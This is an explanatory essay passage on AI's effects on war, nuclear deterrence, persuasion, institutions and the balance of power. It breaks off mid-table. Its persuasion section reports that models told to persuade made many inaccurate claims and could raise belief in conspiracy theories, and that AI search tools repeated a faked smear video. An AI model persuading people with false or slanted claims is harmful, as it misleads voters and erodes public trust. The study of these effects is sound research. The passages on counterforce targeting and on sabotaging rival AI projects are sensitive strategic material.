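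Armies are often slow to learn how to use what they have. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some had thicker armor, but Germany had put radios in its tanks and trained their crews to advance together. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly managed hundreds. Mitre and Joel Predd wrote in a February 2025 RAND paper that breakthroughs rarely produce weapons with immediate, decisive effects, and that nuclear weapons are an exception.

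These objections make a sudden victory through drones unlikely. They apply less well to computer attacks, which would be Mitre's most plausible route, although knocking out an enemy's networks would not by itself capture territory. A country could also gain a lot without a decisive weapon, for example if its drones made a neighbor's tanks useless for a year. (An army that needs fewer soldiers could also be easier for a government to use against its own citizens.)

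Fear of such a weapon could cause a war even if nobody builds one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that leaders who expect a rival to gain a monopoly on power through AI may turn to sabotage or attack the rival's data centers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a state may risk war to stop an adversary that seems about to gain a decisive advantage. It also questions whether the advantage would be decisive, because the other side might still be able to deter an attack. Both works are about superintelligence, but leaders could make the same calculation about a narrower system, and they could be wrong about what it can do.

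### The Shenzhen understanding

Governments could reduce some of these risks by agreeing on which decisions machines may not make. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026), and neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's account, cited in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), uses the broader phrase "always under human control".

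The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a jammed drone choosing between two trucks. He also said no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A single officer who launched a thousand autonomous drones would meet the second standard but probably not the first.

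Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement didn't cover conventional weapons, which are much more likely to be automated first.

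Even a full treaty would be hard to verify. The United States and China both declined to sign an international declaration on responsible military AI, partly because the technology involves secrets neither wants to reveal, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could allow a drone that previously needed a pilot's approval to attack without it.

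The United States and China may find it easier to agree on measures against accidents, because these help both sides and don't require either to give up a weapon. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the American security research group CNAS, made this case before a meeting between the two leaders. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents among the results of Xi's later visit to Washington in September, and says the two militaries are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

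A hotline can help when a crisis lasts for hours, but it can't stop an exchange of fire that takes a minute. To prevent such a fast exchange, each military would have to build delays into its own systems. For example, a system could be allowed to shoot down an incoming drone immediately, but not to attack the base that launched it until an officer has checked. A country can adopt such a rule without a treaty, though its commanders will be tempted to drop it if they think the enemy doesn't have one.

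## Finding hidden nuclear forces and the stability of deterrence

A country with much better drones or cyber weapons than its enemy would still have to fear the enemy's nuclear missiles. AI could remove that threat if it located all of the missiles in time to destroy them. The search seems to suit an AI that is superhuman at only some tasks, because it consists largely of finding faint patterns in huge amounts of sensor data. Public evidence up to late 2026 suggests that no country is close to doing this for missiles carried by submarines, but governments could still react dangerously if they feared it.

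### Why nuclear powers hide their weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. If enough weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities, attacking first would be suicidal. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about AI and nuclear strategy, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying the other state's whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, or shooting down its surviving missiles.

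Satellites can see missile silos, so nuclear powers keep other weapons hidden. Missile submarines stay underwater for months. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no such trucks, and Britain has only submarines. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so one surviving submarine could be enough to make an attack a disaster for the attacker.

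### The chance of finding every submarine

If a country has five submarines at sea and an attacker can independently locate each one with probability p, the chance of locating all five is p⁵.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all five | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 59% | 41% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% |

Deterrence therefore still works when detection is only moderately good. An attacker who could find each submarine half of the time would still almost certainly miss at least one. The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If each attempt works 90% of the time, the 59% chance of success in the table falls to 35%, and the attacker still has to deal with any missiles in silos or on trucks.

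Small nuclear powers are more exposed. Britain owns four missile submarines but may have only one on patrol, and satellites can probably see the ones in port. An adversary with a 50% chance of finding the one at sea would then have about a 50% chance of locating the whole fleet.

The table understates the risk if the attacker relies on one new method of detection, because the method would probably work against all submarines of the same design or against none. For example, a method might have a 50% chance of working, and find each submarine 95% of the time if it works but only 5% of the time if it doesn't. Each submarine's overall chance of being found is still 50%, but the chance of finding all five is 39% (half of 0.95⁵) instead of 3%. An attacker could also test the method by following submarines in peacetime. If the method worked, the attacker would then put its chance of finding all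 five at 77%, while the other side might still think its fleet was safe.

Hiding weapons in several ways gives some protection, since software that recognizes the sound of a submarine can't find a missile truck. The defender can also benefit if the attacker uses the same software everywhere, because one good decoy could fool every copy.

Experts disagree about how much an incomplete attack would matter. In the classic theory of mutually assured destruction, destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes a similar view that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent because a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. But Winter-Levy notes that US policy has long favored "damage limitation",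 which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that accepts this could find AI useful in a nuclear war well before AI can locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons.

### The difficulty of listening for submarines

Concern that hidden nuclear weapons could be found began before current AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers were undermining the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. More accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, while better remote sensing threatens hidden weapons. Both make "counterforce" easier, which means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. An Australian study, described in ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), forecast that missile submarines would probably lose their advantages.

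AI might help navies find submarines by combining clues that mean little separately. An analyst might initially put the odds that a submarine is in a particular patch of sea at 1 to 10,000. If a faint sound is ten times as likely when a submarine is there, hearing it improves the odds to 1 to 1,000. A wake on a satellite radar image and a small magnetic disturbance, each as informative as the sound, would improve them to 1 to 10. The chance is still only about 9%, but the navy would know where to look next. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the clues are independent, and a decoy that sounds like a submarine would make the first clue nearly useless.

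Submarines are physically very hard to detect. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and only low-pitched sound travels far. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide underwater. He argues that there are fundamental limits on how well any algorithm can separate a submarine from background noise. Better software can use more of the information that reaches a sensor, but it can't recover sound that faded before reaching it.

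Covering the ocean with short-range sensors would be very expensive because it is so large. If submarines can roam over 30 million square kilometers and a sensor can hear them from 10 kilometers away, full coverage takes about 95,000 sensors. AI that doubled the range would cut this to about 24,000, because each sensor would cover four times the area. If a new generation of submarines were then quiet enough to halve the range, the number would return to about 95,000.

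Navies are already using AI for part of this work. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes an exercise near Hawaii in July in which helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors and AI helped their crews identify sounds. When the system detected a new sound, operators labeled it, retrained the model and sent the update back to the helicopters. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, says retraining takes less than five minutes and crews can follow eight sensors at once, twice as many as before. These improvements are useful, but they don't show from how far away the system could detect a quiet missile submarine.

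China's plans are more ambitious. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US government commission that China is developing a "Transparent Ocean" network. It would link sensors on the seabed, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine their data. Horowitz considers the network a growing threat to American submarines near China but says it is unlikely to make the ocean fully transparent. The threat matters most for American attack submarines, which would fight near China in a war over Taiwan, because American missile submarines can stay far away.

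Recent studies mostly predict that missile submarines will remain safe. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, could improve detection, and that the gains were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that, for now, physics makes submarines hard to detect. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the same sensors can protect them. Russia and China keep their submarines in defended waters near home, where they can install and maintain sensors more easily than in a distant ocean.

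Underwater drones could in theory follow a submarine once something else had found it, but they have trouble traveling far, moving fast and communicating. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that the US Navy's largest drone submarine is about five years behind schedule.

The Cold War gives some reason for caution about these forecasts. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy was never confident enough that it could destroy them all. But a country's submarines can evidently lose much of their concealment for years, and today's navies don't publish their best tracking results either.

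### Finding missile trucks on land

Trucks that carry nuclear missiles are probably easier for AI to find than submarines, because satellites can photograph them and parades give developers clear pictures to train on. Better software could also find trucks in images that intelligence agencies already have.

But a truck can move before a warhead arrives. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could get anywhere within 30 kilometers of its last known position. If each warhead destroys any truck within 4 kilometers, covering the whole circle would take at least 56 warheads. A missile launched from a nearby submarine might arrive in 10 minutes, which would reduce the number to about 6. A truck that has to stay on a few roads would take fewer warheads than these figures suggest, but they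 show why a recent location is so valuable.

Driving faster is a simple response that can work. If the truck could drive at 90 kilometers an hour, covering the area it could reach in half an hour would take at least 127 warheads. Lalwani says defenders could also hide trucks under nets or in tunnels and build decoys that look and move like them. Such measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis, a country could also attack the satellites, though its enemy might take this as the start of a war.

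An attacker would have to track every truck carrying the other side's nuclear missiles at once, send the locations to its own missiles and strike before the trucks moved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that an attacker would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong. The attacker couldn't rehearse against the real trucks, because the other side might mistake the rehearsal for an attack. So even if an AI seemed to have found every weapon, a president would have little way to check whether some were decoys.

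### Whether a broad lead in AI would be enough

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that these obstacles are mostly matters of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the enemy had no such AI, the defender would have the cost advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork.

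A country with this lead could build large fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived a disarming strike. It could also use accurate, low-yield warheads in the strike, and Pimpale estimates that these would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll might make leaders less reluctant to order a strike.

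This would take much broader AI than software that is superhuman only at combining sensor data. The AI would have to do most of the design and testing of spacecraft, missiles and drones, and factories would still have to build them. Some physical limits would remain regardless of spending. The lasers Pimpale describes need clear weather and can't detect a submarine deeper than about 200 meters. Attackers can also add cheap decoys to their missiles, which makes interception more expensive.

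Large projects like these would give rivals years of warning, but better analysis of existing data might give none. Winter-Levy notes that other states might not know the United States had made such a breakthrough. They would also be slow to replace vulnerable equipment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first of America's new missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Crews can change patrol routes and use new decoys much sooner, so a secret breakthrough would be most dangerous in the months before the other side learned of it.

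### How fear can destabilize without a breakthrough

Governments act on what they believe an enemy can do. A country with five submarines that thinks each has a 50% chance of being found can be 97% sure that at least one would survive. If it came to believe that a new detection method had raised the chance to 90%, it would need 33 submarines to be equally sure. If it built them, its rival might expand its own nuclear forces too, even if the detection method had never worked.

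Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could in principle fly very long distances around defenses, may be this kind of insurance. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes it partly as a hedge against future missile defenses, although experts don't think Russia is about to lose its ability to retaliate. The missile could make deterrence more stable if it reassures Russia. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, other countries might think an attack had begun.

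A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike also has a reason to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack, which could leave its leaders less time to think. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and reported a malfunction. A policy of immediate launch, or a system that retaliated automatically, would give people less opportunity to make that kind of judgment. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that countries may automate retaliation because they fear a strike that would cut their leaders off from their forces.

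The most dangerous response is to attack first. Leaders might believe that being struck first would be 25% worse for their country than striking first and suffering any retaliation. If they wanted only to minimize this harm, and peace would bring none, they would attack only if they thought an enemy strike was more than 80% likely (1/1.25). If they expected an enemy first strike to destroy their whole arsenal, they might consider being struck first twice as bad as striking first, and would then attack if they thought an enemy strike was more than 50% likely. Real leaders don't calculate like this, but they would feel similar pressure, and each side would know that the other felt it.

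Some protective measures cause dangers of their own. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a government that lets junior officers launch missiles, in case an enemy cuts its communications, makes an unauthorized launch more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take such risks with AI. Governments might therefore reduce the danger by being careful about what they claim AI can do, since claiming to be able to track every enemy submarine could do much of the same harm as actually being able to.

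### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose deterring dangerous AI projects before they produce a decisive weapon. They argue that a state would be discouraged from trying to dominate the world through AI if it expected rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

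The proposed threats escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the project. It could then secretly sabotage a model's training, for example by corrupting its data, and later openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centers would come near the end, followed by threats to other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building data centers underground to protect them would be impractical, because construction would take three to five times as long as normal and could bring a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

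One objection is that a state may not know what its rival is building. A satellite can see a large data center but not what runs inside it. An AI that only searched sonar recordings for submarines might need far less computing power than a general system, so a navy could probably train it in an ordinary military facility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest more spying and agreed inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. They admit that such AI inspectors are speculative. Even if the inspectors worked, they could check only sites that a country had declared or spies had found.

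States would also have to decide when a project had gone too far. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same data center can run both a chatbot and weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services and to say in advance how they would respond. They list setting thresholds among the problems that need continual adjustment. This is realistic, but it leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding.

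Pimpale points out that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a rival with a large enough lead will already have trained the AI it needs. So a state would have to act when it had the least evidence that the rival's project was dangerous. If it waited until the rival's AI had found its submarines, destroying the data center might not help, because the rival could have copies of the software elsewhere.

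The threat could also cause the war it was supposed to prevent. Pimpale expects that physical attacks on data centers or researchers would probably start wars. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks should usually be enough, and that countries should build large data centers far from cities to limit deaths if someone attacks them. Secret sabotage would be less provocative, but it might deter less, since engineers could mistake it for an ordinary bug. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want every state's readiness to sabotage to be widely known, even if individual attacks are secret. They see the standoff as temporary and hope it would push states toward inspections.

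A threat to bomb a data center may not be believable. Winter-Levy observes that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure how bad it would be if another country won the race to AGI. A country whose submarines were still safe might rely on them rather than risk a war over AI, but it would have much more reason to carry out the threat if it thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

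## Mass persuasion and institutions that relied on costly effort

AI could disrupt public life in two ways. It could persuade people better or more cheaply than humans can. It could also make letters, essays and legal filings so easy to write that institutions can no longer treat them as evidence of effort, sincerity or ability. By late 2026, easily produced text was already straining some institutions, but AI persuasion had shown little visible effect outside experiments.

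### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

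Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Telling them to rely on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than storytelling or moral appeals did. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Using it raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI away from people with small budgets.

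The more persuasive models and instructions were usually less accurate. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on facts reduced its share from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

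In a newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and with professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

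| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13–14 |

The AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. So it is superhuman at producing relevant claims quickly, but this study doesn't show that it argues better than a good debater when both write at a similar speed and length. The rules also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, as a real campaigner could.

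AI changed people's behavior as well as their stated opinions. When people could give a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers raised them by 7 pence. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and it had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters less to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election.

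Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policy. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and another moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Shifts of that size could still decide a close election if enough people talked to such chatbots.

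### Whether real audiences pay attention

Participants in these experiments were paid, and most voters are unlikely to spend 15 minutes discussing tax policy with an AI. Both research teams raise this objection. The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is roughly the share who engage multiplied by the effect on those who do. If 1% engage and each moves by 12 points, the average effect is 0.12 points.

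The 2026 US campaigns suggest that 1% is a reasonable estimate of the reply rate for AI text messages. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, an AI assistant supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million people, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A texting company told NPR, in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If one in ten of the people who replied in Wisconsin had changed their vote, about 1,000 votes would have shifted, which could decide only an extremely close race, and the liberal candidate won easily.

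Even if AI writes its messages for free, a campaign still has to pay to get people to read them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

AI advertisements and faked videos seem to have had little effect on the November midterms either. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared in the most fakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (CNA, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though experts told CNA that the real harm may have been to trust. An election result is weak evidence about the effect on votes or trust, because nobody knows what Talarico's margin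 would have been without the fakes. Researchers could get better evidence by texting a random half of a state's undecided voters and comparing how the two halves voted.

The objection is weaker for AI that people already consult. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Far fewer deliberately use chatbots for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% said in October that they were using one for information about the elections. If a slanted search tool moved half of all voters by 2 points, the average effect would be 1 point, about eight times that of the texting campaign above.

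So far, the problem with chatbots' answers about voting has been mistakes rather than deliberate slant. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a Princeton researcher's finding that chatbots and AI summaries correctly answered about 92–95% of questions about how to vote, though they did worse in Spanish. A separate test of seven chatbots, reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), found that 14% of answers about voting were wrong or outdated. Such mistakes can stop someone from voting, but they mostly don't favor one party.

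A faked story can do more damage if an AI tool repeats it, because someone who would distrust an anonymous video might believe the same claim in a search summary. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

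### Why a good letter used to be informative

Text that is easy to produce can cause harm even if it changes nobody's political views. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some editors published them because the writing seemed professional. Competent writing used to be some evidence that a reporter was real, because it took skill and time.

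Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. A signal is informative only if sending it takes more effort than it is worth for unsuitable people, but not for suitable ones. Suppose that a job interview is worth $100 to an applicant. A well-researched letter takes a suitable applicant $40 worth of time, but an unsuitable one $150, because the work is unfamiliar, so only suitable people write one. If 20 of 100 possible applicants are suitable, the employer receives well-researched letters from only those 20.

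If AI cuts these costs to $2 and $5, the letter still costs unsuitable people more, but everyone now finds it worth writing. The employer receives 100 good letters, each with only a 20% chance of coming from a suitable person. The employer has five times as much to read and can't use the letters to tell who is suitable.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became common, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, but afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to simulate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

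These percentages come from a simulation in which the signal disappears completely, so they probably overstate the effect in markets where employers can interview people or check their work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines another freelancing site, which introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 51%, even though only a minority of applications used the tool. Employers gave more weight to reviews of a worker's previous jobs, which makes it harder for people without a history to get started.

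### Strain on courts, schools and public consultations

Similar problems have appeared in institutions that read a lot of text, though few have measured them well. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material, such as nonexistent precedents. These are a tiny share of all cases, and a judge can catch an invented precedent by looking it up. Weak filings that cite real cases take longer to deal with.

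Scientific peer review is under more strain. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Submissions had risen by more than half in a year, though growth in the field also contributed. Reviewers with too many papers to read have more reason to let AI read them, which makes acceptance a less reliable sign of quality.

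In schools and universities, an essay is supposed to show that the student understands the subject. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to online exams under the names of 33 invented psychology students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the AI answers as suspicious, and the AI answers got higher grades on average than those of real students. Universities can return to supervised exams, but these can't test everything a long essay could.

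Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments before language models. In 2017 an American regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were easy to group because they used the same wording, but AI can word every comment differently. Kreps and Kriner sent about 7,000 state legislators letters written by people or by GPT-3, a 2020 model, and the reply rate for the AI's letters was less than two percentage points lower.

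Opinion polls could become unreliable in a similar way. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and surveys of simulated people among the year's new difficulties. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch careless or automated answers. Adding 10 to 52 AI-generated responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

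Most of these institutions can find other evidence by interviewing people, verifying identities or charging a small fee that they refund for serious submissions. But any requirement that takes real time or money also deters some people who have a good case but little to spare, and institutions often invited letters and comments because anyone could send them for free.

### Emotional dependence

In a June report, Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten people said they use chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they use them for companionship. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

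These numbers show how many vulnerable people use chatbots, but not how many are harmed by them. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and chatbots may have helped some. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that heavier users became lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but lonely people may also choose to use chatbots more. The evidence is a good reason for better safeguards, but it doesn't show harm to whole populations.

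### How AI could improve public judgment

The same skills could help people understand the world better. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI could change how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before anything like superintelligence exists. The effect on society might at first be about as large as that of social media, and could later be comparable to that of literacy or liberal democracy. Forethought suggests that strategic foresight could become more like weather forecasting, and that people could then avoid major mistakes they make today.

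AI forecasting has improved quickly enough to make this plausible. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

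The scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened. If the bots gave an event 50% and it occurred, the professionals would typically have given it 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, they would have given it 50.1%. Forecasting suits current AI partly because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens.

Forecasts can be very valuable even if they are far from certain. Suppose an epidemic costs a country $100 million, preparing for one costs $10 million and prevents the whole loss, and an epidemic happens in one year out of ten. Always preparing and never preparing both cost $10 million a year on average. Suppose a forecaster can then identify the one year in six when the chance of an epidemic is 50%, and the chance in the other years is 2%. Preparing only in the dangerous years costs an average of about $1.7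 million a year, and epidemics in the other years cost another $1.7 million. The average total cost falls by two-thirds, to about $3.3 million a year.

A public record of forecasts could also replace some of the signals that stopped being reliable when text became so easy to produce. Anyone can now write a convincing article about next year's inflation, but it is much harder to make a hundred correct forecasts. Voters could compare ministers' predictions with those of an AI that had a good record, and journalists could do the same with experts' predictions.

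AI can also help people check facts. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In tests that Ahmed describes, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, though most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video. In another set of trials, conducted in Britain, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

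The main doubt is whether AI persuades people of what is true or of whatever it is instructed to argue. Costello and colleagues later found that GPT-4o could increase belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it could reduce it. When they told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. People may not notice false claims on their own. In the 2026 debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

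The benefits therefore depend largely on the companies that train the most popular assistants, and on whether customers prefer accurate answers to flattering ones. Forethought warns that assistants could mislead people instead of improving their thinking, and calls for ways to measure which tools deserve trust. Governments that control an assistant could mislead people deliberately. Forecasting contests also use questions that have definite answers, often within months, so they can't settle whether a tax is fair. And a government can ignore a forecast it dislikes.

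### What would turn strain into upheaval

Most of these problems grow slowly enough for institutions to respond, but an institution that is nearly at capacity can deteriorate quickly. Suppose a court can handle 100 filings a day and receives 95. A 5% increase causes no backlog. If AI raises filings by 50%, to about 142 a day, the backlog after a year is more than 10,000 cases, and a new case waits about five months. If this happened to courts, benefit offices and immigration services at once, it could amount to the failure of a basic public system. These institutions could use AI to sort the filings, but people would then have a reason to tailor their filings to the AI.

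Sudden damage is more likely when people have to act before anyone can check a claim. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. They had real reasons to worry, and AI played no known part. But bank runs are a better target for AI-generated rumors than most elections, because they don't require lasting persuasion or a majority and because customers pay close attention to messages about their savings. Deposit insurance reduces the danger because insured customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money.

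A disputed election could be the most serious case. If the result were very close, both sides could flood courts and newspapers with invented testimony and recordings, and people could dismiss real evidence as fake. This could cause upheaval even if AI changed few votes, because the losers might not believe the count. Officials could still settle the result by recounting paper ballots by hand while people from both parties watch.

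## Shifts of power between governments, companies and citizens

AI could reduce rulers' need for soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders. An election can remove a government only if these people accept the result. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The security forces didn't fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, but many of them held back, and lawmakers voted within hours to end it.

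*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people. States rely on citizens for taxes, administration and military service, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces. AI that is superhuman at only some tasks could weaken some of these dependencies long before others.

| Whom rulers need | What AI would have to do instead | Position in late 2026 |
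|---|---|---|
| Informers and censors | Recognize faces, sort messages | Largely possible |
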